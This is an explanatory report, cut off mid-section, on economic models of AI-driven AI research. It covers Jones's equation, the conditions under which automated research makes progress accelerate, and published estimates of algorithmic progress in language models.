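# Economic models of AI research and the difficulty of fitting them to data

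## The inputs, outputs and basic equation of AI research

Economic models of AI research describe, in a few equations, how the people and computers an AI laboratory devotes to research produce more capable AI systems. Economists developed such models to explain growth in whole economies, and have adapted them to AI because AI systems now do part of the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems (AI R&D). If a better system speeds up the research that leads to the next one, progress might accelerate by itself. Whether it does depends mainly on how much research the AI systems add and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Researchers can use a model to identify the quantities that would settle the question, then try to measure them.

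### What goes in and what comes out

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. In practice, the two are steps in one process. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers have to design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and add the improvement to a core model's training run. A problem at any step can delay all the others.

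A laboratory spends researchers' time, experiment compute and inference compute on this work. Experiment compute is the computing power for test runs, for instance training a small model twice, with and without a proposed change, to see which version learns better. Inference compute is the power for running models that have already finished training. What counts here is mostly the running of models that do research work, such as coding agents, which write and run software on a researcher's behalf. This input was probably small until such agents arrived, and it has grown quickly. Before June 2026 the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked; by mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human one. (The ratio compares hours, not achievements.)

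Training compute is the computing power used for the final training of a model that goes to users. It may come from the same chips as experiment compute, but experiments produce knowledge about how to train models, and the final run applies that knowledge. Experiments also use much more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, which here include all training that did not directly shape a public product.

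On the output side, research yields better algorithms, and better algorithms yield more capable models. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles A. As a yardstick, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability depends on both A and training compute, T. In the simplest version, only the product A × T matters, so doubling either one gives the same gain.

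Laboratories do not always classify outputs this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* listed lines of code and research experiments among the outputs of research, along with an internal index of model capability. In an economic model, code and experiments are intermediate steps, because a researcher can write twice as much code without finding a better algorithm.

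Two measures of capability recur in this literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, with success on harder benchmarks counting for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by placing the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

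*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation behind the measure, puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and finds that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

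When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities have since kept rising and become harder to measure.

### Jones's equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s had a "scale effect": an economy with more researchers was supposed to grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, but with research effort R in place of research labour, its central equation is

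dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. R is an index that combines researchers, experiment compute and inference compute into one number. This requires the substantial assumption that they all act on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues accept this assumption because it lets them use the record of human research to work out what AI research would achieve.

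The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster improvements come when more research is done at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. Economists usually expect a lower value because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Two teams may hunt the same bug, for example, or unknowingly test the same idea. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate of improvement by only 41%, and a laboratory needs four times the effort to double it.

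The exponent β (beta) governs how past success affects later work. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, R^λ A^(−β). When β is positive, this growth rate falls as A rises, unless R rises too. Ideas get harder to find, perhaps because researchers take the easy improvements first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) documented this pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. In their best-known example, computer chip density kept doubling regularly, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

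An example with small numbers illustrates what happens when research effort stops growing. If λ and β both equal one and time is counted in whole years, each year's gain in A equals that year's research effort.

| Year | A with effort constant at 1 | Growth over the year | A with effort of 1, 2, 4, 8 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
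| 3 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 25% | 16 | 100% |

With constant effort, A keeps rising by the same amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of A. More generally, at constant effort each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long. With β = 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long, so the doubling time is 32 times longer after ten doublings. Constant effort sustains a constant growth rate only if β = 0.

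### Elasticities, log points and balanced growth

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In an equation that multiplies powers of the inputs, the elasticities are the exponents. One percent more research effort raises the speed of improvement by about λ percent, and a one percent increase in A changes it by about (1 − β) percent.

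The elasticity with respect to A determines how growth changes over time at constant effort. Growth slows if the elasticity is below one, as in the table, stays steady if it equals one, and accelerates if it is above one. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below one in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They also caution that elasticities can change over time. Jones's equation keeps its exponents constant for convenience, but an acceleration may end if their values change.

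Quantities in AI often double or triple within a year. Percentages are awkward for growth this fast because they don't add across years. Growth of 200% in each of two years makes 800% in total, not 400%. Economists therefore often state growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the new level divided by the old. Something that triples in a year grows by ln 3, about 1.10 log points, and something that doubles grows by ln 2, about 0.69. When growth factors are multiplied, their log points add. If algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute doubles in the same year, their product grows sixfold, which is ln 6, or 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79 log points. The 700-fold gain on the GPT-2 yardstick is 6.55 log points over seven years, or 0.94 a year, which is an annual growth factor of about 2.5.

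A balanced growth path is a period in which inputs and outputs all grow at constant rates, not necessarily the same one. For the growth rate R^λ A^(−β) to hold still, the push from rising effort has to cancel the drag from harder ideas:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

Algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. In the right-hand half of the table that ratio is one, and both double every year. If λ = 0.5, β = 1 and effort triples every year, A would keep growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year (0.55 log points). Growth also returns to its steady rate after departing from it. If A grows faster than this rate for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more quickly than effort does, and growth slows again.

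The ratio λ/β is the return to research, written r. On a balanced growth path, it is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can then calculate r from two growth rates alone, which explains much of the path's appeal. Cunningham and colleagues consider past algorithmic progress smooth enough to make this a reasonable benchmark, but they do not expect it to hold if feedback from AI pushes research off the path.

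### Calibration and estimation

The parameters of such a model can be set by calibration or by estimation, and the meaning of a result depends on which method was used. Calibration takes the values from separate sources. For example, a heating engineer could predict how fast a house cools on a winter night by looking up how much heat brick, glass and roof tiles let through. Estimation, or fitting, chooses the values that best reproduce observed data. The engineer could switch off the heating, record the indoor temperature every hour and choose the rate of heat loss that best reproduces the record. Estimation also tests the model in a way that calibration does not, because if no rate of heat loss reproduces the readings, something is wrong with the model.

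Jones's equation is hard to estimate because different parameter values can fit the same data equally well, a problem economists call a failure of identification. When A and R grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so λ = β = 0.5 fits exactly as well as λ = β = 1.

Calibration is common and respectable in economics. Jones and Williams, for instance, calibrated a growth model to data on firms and whole economies and concluded that market economies typically invest too little in R&D. They then varied the parameters within reasonable limits, as economists usually do when they can't fit the whole model, and the conclusion held.

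The ECI is an example of estimation. Epoch AI uses a method from school testing that makes students comparable even when they sat different exams. It infers each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the observed scores. Anyone can then compare the scores implied by the fitted curves with the models' actual scores.

By December 2026, researchers had estimated single parts of the loop from AI systems to AI research and back, and had calibrated the whole loop with numbers taken from elsewhere. No published work appears to have estimated all the parts together from observed data and tested the fit. In a note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues call their own calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

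### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

This loop is popularly called recursive self-improvement, but people mean very different things by the term. According to the same METR note, they agree only that it involves feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some apply it to any such feedback, however weak. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others for fully autonomous AI development.

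*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from 1965 onwards. Definitions vary even within one author's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark co-wrote, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In a newsletter of the same month, Clark called that the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

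Recursive self-improvement has already happened by the weakest definition but not by the strongest, so the term means little unless it is defined. Progress would not necessarily accelerate even if AI systems did all of the research. With a large enough β, each improvement would be so much harder to find than the last that progress would slow. In that case, the mathematician I. J. Good was wrong to write in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an "intelligence explosion".

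Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about self-sustaining acceleration, a term this report also uses. It means AI progress that keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of physical compute stay constant. People may still do some of the research. In the table above, growth faded when research effort was constant. But once AI systems supply part of R, better algorithms can raise research effort with the same staff and chips. Whether progress keeps speeding up then depends on whether that gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

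## How feedback from AI to AI research becomes a testable condition

### When AI systems do all the research

The feedback is easiest to analyse if AI systems do all of the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers make AI systems more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes two papers. After that, improvements get harder to find, and each doubling takes either 3 times or 1.5 times as many papers as the one before.

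| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, the papers needed grow faster than the number of researchers, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If each needs only 50% more papers, the number of researchers grows faster, and each doubling takes 25% less time. Taken literally, the second case leads to infinite efficiency after eight months. But efficiency has limits, and Eth and Davidson expect the return to research to fall towards zero as algorithms approach those limits.

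Jones's equation gives the same result in general form. If research effort R grows in step with algorithmic efficiency A, then A can take the place of R:

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the exponent is above one. This happens when λ is larger than β, so that the return to research, r = λ/β, exceeds one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the toy example, nobody duplicates anyone's work, so λ is one, and r is 0.63 when the number of papers triples and 1.71 when it rises by half.

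Davidson and Houlden (2025) argue in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that growth that would fade at constant research effort can accelerate when better software adds to the research input, even though ideas get harder to find. Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, then much more slowly in the years after.

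Research effort may not keep pace with A, however, because experiments need chips as well as researchers. Davidson and Houlden therefore write research effort as L^α × E^(1−α), where L is the labour of the AI researchers and E is experiment compute. If E stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only 2^α, and progress accelerates only if αλ/β exceeds one. Their median assumption for α is 0.5, which means λ/β must exceed two. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments. They leave open how much this would help.

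Training time may also be an obstacle, because many improvements only help once a laboratory has trained a new model with them, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, though they have no data on whether developers can keep shortening runs without giving up most of the progress.

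### When people still do part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI systems do all the research. In their baseline model, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. How fast algorithms improve depends on human researchers, capability and the algorithms already found. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, which is the self-loop already in Jones's equation, with an elasticity of 1 − β. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop.

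The strength of a chain of effects is the product of the elasticities along it. If one percent more A raises C by 0.5%, and one percent more C speeds up research by 0.8%, then one percent more A speeds up research by 0.4% through this chain. Adding the self-loop gives the total elasticity:

total elasticity = (1 − β) + (elasticity of research speed to C) × (elasticity of C to A)

With human labour and compute held constant, progress accelerates if the total is above one. Suppose β is 0.5, so the self-loop also contributes 0.5. The total is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and growth fades. If AI systems become more useful to researchers, so that one percent more capability speeds up research by 1.2% instead of 0.8%, this raises the core loop's contribution from 0.4 to 0.6. The total is then 1.1, and growth accelerates.

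At first the two cases would look much alike. At 0.9, each doubling of A takes about 7% longer than the last, and at 1.1 it takes about 7% less time. It takes ten doublings for the doubling time to double in the first case and halve in the second. Anyone tracking only algorithmic efficiency would need a long and accurate record to tell the two cases apart, which is a reason to measure the separate elasticities.

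If the total stayed at 1.1 forever, A would become infinite after about 15 times as long as the first doubling took. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this outcome, but a self-sustaining acceleration may stop long before A becomes infinite.

The condition does not include the share of research that AI systems perform, so progress could in principle accelerate while people still do much of the work, if better AI systems add enough to what the whole laboratory achieves. Cunningham and colleagues also do not specify a formula for how people, AI systems and experiment compute combine. They think that such a formula would depend on how human and artificial researchers differ, which nobody understands well, but that researchers may be able to measure the elasticity directly.

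This removes an assumption, but a measured elasticity describes only the conditions under which it was measured. If AI systems learn to write all the code but remain poor at choosing experiments, human judgement becomes the scarce input, and further gains in coding ability add less and less to research speed. A shortage of compute for experiments or inference would have a similar effect. In the model, these bottlenecks lower the elasticity of research speed with respect to C, possibly from above the threshold to below it, without changing the condition itself.

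### Three factors to measure

To connect the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues reintroduce the index of research effort, R. Capability now raises research effort, and research effort speeds up algorithmic progress with elasticity λ. Let u be the elasticity of research effort to capability, and v the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The condition becomes

(1 − β) + λuv > 1

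Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λuv > β. Dividing by β then gives

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

or r × u × v > 1. The division is valid only if β is positive. If β were negative, progress would accelerate at constant effort, without any help from AI.

In the toy case, let λ be 0.5, so that r is one. The elasticity v is 0.5, and u is 1.6, which is the elasticity of research speed with respect to capability, 0.8, divided by λ. The product is 0.8, and growth fades. In the accelerating case, u is 2.4 and the product is 1.2. These products differ from the totals of 0.9 and 1.1, but the first is still below one and the second above it.

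Each factor requires different evidence. Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates on a balanced growth path. To estimate u, they need to know how much more research a laboratory gets done when it switches to a better model. They can estimate v from how capability rises with training compute, provided that better algorithms and more compute affect capability in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues consider u the hardest of the three to measure and v the best measured.

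The arbitrary scale of capability indices doesn't matter here, as long as u and v use the same one. Replacing C with its square would double v, because a one percent rise in A would raise the new measure by twice as large a percentage. It would also halve u, because a one percent rise in the new measure would correspond to a rise of only about half a percent in C. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each additional point multiplies C by the same factor.

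The three-factor condition reduces to r > 1 when u × v equals one, that is, when one percent more algorithmic efficiency leads to one percent more research effort. This holds in Eth and Davidson's case because AI systems are the only researchers and their total labour grows in proportion to A. When experiment compute is fixed, as in Davidson and Houlden, u × v equals α. The product may be lower while people still do much of the research, but the model also allows it to exceed one, for example if a smarter model helps research more than a proportionate number of extra copies of the old one would.

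The published values of r are therefore not all comparable. Davidson and Houlden define the level of AI software broadly, so that a gain in capability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers. They estimate that doubling training efficiency produces about two such doublings, and they include both this factor and α in r. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, r covers only algorithmic efficiency and total research effort, while u and v account for those two effects. Multiplying Davidson and Houlden's r by u and v would therefore count the effects twice.

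### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

So far C has stood for every kind of capability. Research on algorithms may need only some of them, such as writing fast code and tuning a training run against a clear numerical target. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. In this version of the model, only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so only they belong in the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate with much less effect outside AI laboratories.

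Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of A multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability to A. If the total elasticity in the research loop is 1.1, a 1% increase in A raises the growth rate of A by 0.1%. If the same increase also lowers the elasticity of broad capability to A by 0.2%, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

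Economists call the percentage change in an elasticity a superelasticity. The condition for broad capabilities is that the total elasticity plus the superelasticity exceeds one. In this example, the superelasticity is −0.2 and the sum is 0.9, so the condition is not met.

Cunningham and colleagues find a narrow acceleration plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while other abilities may depend on data that are hard to obtain. The boundary between narrow and broad acceleration is not sharp, however, because the same methods would probably help with other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. A narrow system might also discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which could speed up progress in everything else.

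This distinction makes measurement harder. Researchers would need separate indices for the capabilities that help AI research and for those that matter elsewhere, because a single average such as the ECI merges them. They would also need to know how each relationship curves as algorithms improve, and curvature takes more data to estimate than a slope. Cunningham and colleagues put the superelasticity for the ECI near zero, because the index has risen by roughly equal steps each time training compute has grown by a given factor. That inference fails if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.

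### Temporary growth spurts

AI systems will probably be better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues show what follows with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. The efficiency of the first is A1 and that of the second is A2, and AI helps to improve only the second. The compute costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

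Suppose that each process initially uses 50 units of compute, and that AI systems then double the efficiency of the second three times.

| Doublings of A2 | Compute for first process | Compute for second process | Total | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Second process's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 20% |
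| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 11% |

The first process still takes 50 units however good the second becomes, so overall efficiency can never more than double. The elasticity of A to A2 equals the second process's share of the compute, which falls from 0.5 to 0.11 after A2 doubles three times. Because this elasticity is one of the links in the feedback loop, the loop weakens each time the second process improves. An acceleration that looks self-sustaining at the start is then only temporary, unless AI systems also begin to improve the first process.

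A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its maximum efficiency. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its theoretical capacity, perfect programs could only double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

A measurement of u during a spurt would overstate how much AI will help later. To detect this, researchers would have to record which kinds of algorithms AI systems improve and how much of the total compute each kind accounts for. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results take few resources to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures, where checking takes more.

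### Several loops at once

Some of the feedback passes through more than one stock of technology or equipment. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate the efficiency of training a model from the efficiency of running it. Better models help researchers improve both. When models run more efficiently, the same chips yield more AI research, which speeds up work on training.

Two stocks can accelerate together even if neither could sustain acceleration alone. Suppose a 1% increase in training efficiency speeds up its own further improvement by 0.9%, and a 1% increase in running efficiency speeds up its own by 0.8%. These effects fall short of the threshold of 1 by 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose also that a 1% increase in either stock speeds up improvement in the other by 0.2%. The product of these two cross-effects is 0.04, which is larger than the product of the two gaps, 0.02, so the system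 accelerates. If the cross-effects were 0.1 each, their product would be 0.01, and growth would fade.

For any number of stocks, the test uses a table, or matrix, of each stock's effect on the growth of each other stock. For one combination of percentage increases in the stocks, their growth rates rise by the same percentages multiplied by a common factor, called the dominant eigenvalue. In the example, raising training efficiency by 1% and running efficiency by 0.78% speeds up their improvement by 1.06% and 0.82%. The factor is therefore about 1.06, and growth accelerates because it is above one.

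Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived the general condition for explosive growth in an economy with several research sectors. In their model, automation can overcome diminishing returns in two ways: progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if automation spread across tasks quickly enough.

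Cunningham and colleagues also apply the eigenvalue condition to a financial feedback loop. More capable AI systems raise output (either national income or a single AI company's revenue), and the proceeds pay for more data and more compute for training, experiments and inference. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening for a single company. Compute no longer stays constant in this version, so "self-sustaining" here means that the added output pays for the growth of AI's own inputs.

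If these inputs grow in proportion to the output that finances them, the eigenvalue condition becomes a requirement that three terms sum to more than one. The first term is the core loop, r × u × v. The second covers capability gains from the additional training compute and data, and the third covers faster algorithmic progress from the additional experiment and inference compute. In the toy case where progress faded, the core loop contributed 0.8. If the other two terms added 0.15 and 0.10, the total would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate instead.

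The expanded condition requires five more elasticities:

- output to capability
- capability to training compute
- capability to data
- research speed to experiment compute
- research speed to inference compute

Some of these loops also take time because they involve the physical world. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop, which is partly why they calibrate only the version without them.

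The elasticity of output to capability is especially hard to estimate. Surveys and national accounts provide little direct evidence of how much AI has raised output. A company's revenue is easier to observe, but AI laboratories pay for much of their computing power with money from investors, who respond to what they expect future models to earn. To measure this feedback, researchers would have to estimate how much more money a laboratory can raise, and on what terms, when its models improve.

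## Measuring algorithmic progress and its effect on capability

The condition r × u × v > 1 depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which enters r, and how much it raises capability, which is v. Neither can be observed directly, whereas a laboratory can count its chips and staff. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the rise in capability comes from growth in training compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth in a similar way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, which they call the Solow residual.

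### The residual method

Suppose a laboratory releases a model that scores 130 on a capability index, and a year later releases another that scores 145 and took four times as much compute to train. To divide the 15-point gain between compute and algorithms, we need to know how many points extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, the two doublings explain 10 of the 15. The other 5 points are worth one more doubling, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The new model performs as well as the old methods would have with eight times the first model's compute. The product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, A × T, is called effective compute.

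The result is very sensitive to the assumed slope:

| Points per doubling of compute | Doublings of effective compute behind the 15 points | Doublings of training compute | Doublings left for algorithms | Growth in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.4-fold |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8-fold |

In log points, the growth of A is the growth of capability divided by the slope, minus the growth of training compute. The slope should come from models that differ only in compute. Newer models usually use both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing models from different years would mix the two effects. Researchers instead use families such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers trained several sizes with nearly the same methods.

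### Published estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) provide the usual historical baseline in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, its amount of training text and how well it predicted standard test texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, and added terms that let the same size and data produce a lower error each year. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which later papers usually round to three.

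Over nine years, their estimates compound to a gain of about 22,000-fold, but their data contain no direct evidence of a gain of even 10,000-fold. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

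Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, one percent more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log points a year, which requires effective compute to grow by about 2.6 log points a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it contributes 1.4 log points, leaving about 1.2 for algorithmic progress. Their own estimate of algorithmic progress, calculated from models with both a measured horizon and a compute estimate, is 1.265 log points a year, or 3.5-fold annual growth.

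Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. But the slope comes from only two model families, and it appears to flatten for the largest models. If compute becomes less effective at that scale, algorithms account for more of the progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the choice of model family. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) averaged the slopes of three Llama generations and found that algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year. The first generation alone gives an estimate of fivefold, the second fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. They could not explain why Llama 3.1's slope was so much lower.

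Another approach avoids the slope by picking a level of capability and tracking how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time. Few models have both similar scores and known compute, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, efficiency would grow 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

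Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho based this estimate on judgement rather than a fitted model, and it covers all training, including post-training. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, alone accounted for roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Prices provide evidence on a different kind of efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithmic progress, they used only models with downloadable weights, which limits the influence of competition on the price trend, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. This left a fall of about threefold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence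 Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses their figure of 3.22-fold a year for a test of graduate-level science questions.

This figure measures how cheaply a trained model runs, whereas A measures how cheaply a laboratory can train one. Tadepalli prefers the running-cost figure because running costs determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured that several estimates fall around three or four, because those estimates measure different things. It attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation can make a capability cheap to use without making the large model cheaper to train.

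| Source | Evidence | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by 231 models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (range across Llama families) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
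| Gundlach and colleagues, as used by Tadepalli | Inference prices | 3.22-fold | 1.54 to 6.75 (90%) |

The estimates support growth of several-fold a year but are too imprecise to narrow the rate much further. This imprecision is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's calibration of the whole loop.

Newer data will not easily narrow the range. The residual method needs each model's training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these figures have been scarce and uncertain since 2024. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend. Any error in the compute figures causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the second model in the example above had used eight times as much compute, not four times, the same scores would imply no algorithmic progress.

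Distillation makes algorithmic progress even harder to measure, because the compute used to train the large model is usually not counted towards the small one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If it were treated as an ordinary model, it would appear to be a 30-fold algorithmic advance.

### Better data or better algorithms

The residual includes everything other than training compute that improves a model, including better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data account for a large part of it. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics,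 code and multiple-choice questions chosen to build the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge draws on experience in the field and acknowledges offering little detailed evidence, but proposes testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, much less than the 44-fold reduction implied by multiplying the separate effects.

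These results support Millidge's argument at small scale. The largest training runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model in 2024. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because they have less capacity to spare for poor text. Their efficiency measure also captures little of one of the main achievements of architecture research, keeping very large training runs from breaking down. They did not test synthetic data or post-training.

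Better data still count as algorithmic progress under the definition of A, but they complicate Jones's equation. Laboratories buy much of their specialised data from outside companies, so some of the growth in A may come from spending that an index of researchers and compute leaves out. Data aimed closely at benchmarks may also raise scores more than they raise a model's usefulness in research. But AI systems may be well suited to improving data, because they can test a new filter by training a small model on the filtered data.

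### Gains that appear only at large scale

The residual method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without major innovations of the past decade. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from switching to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7.

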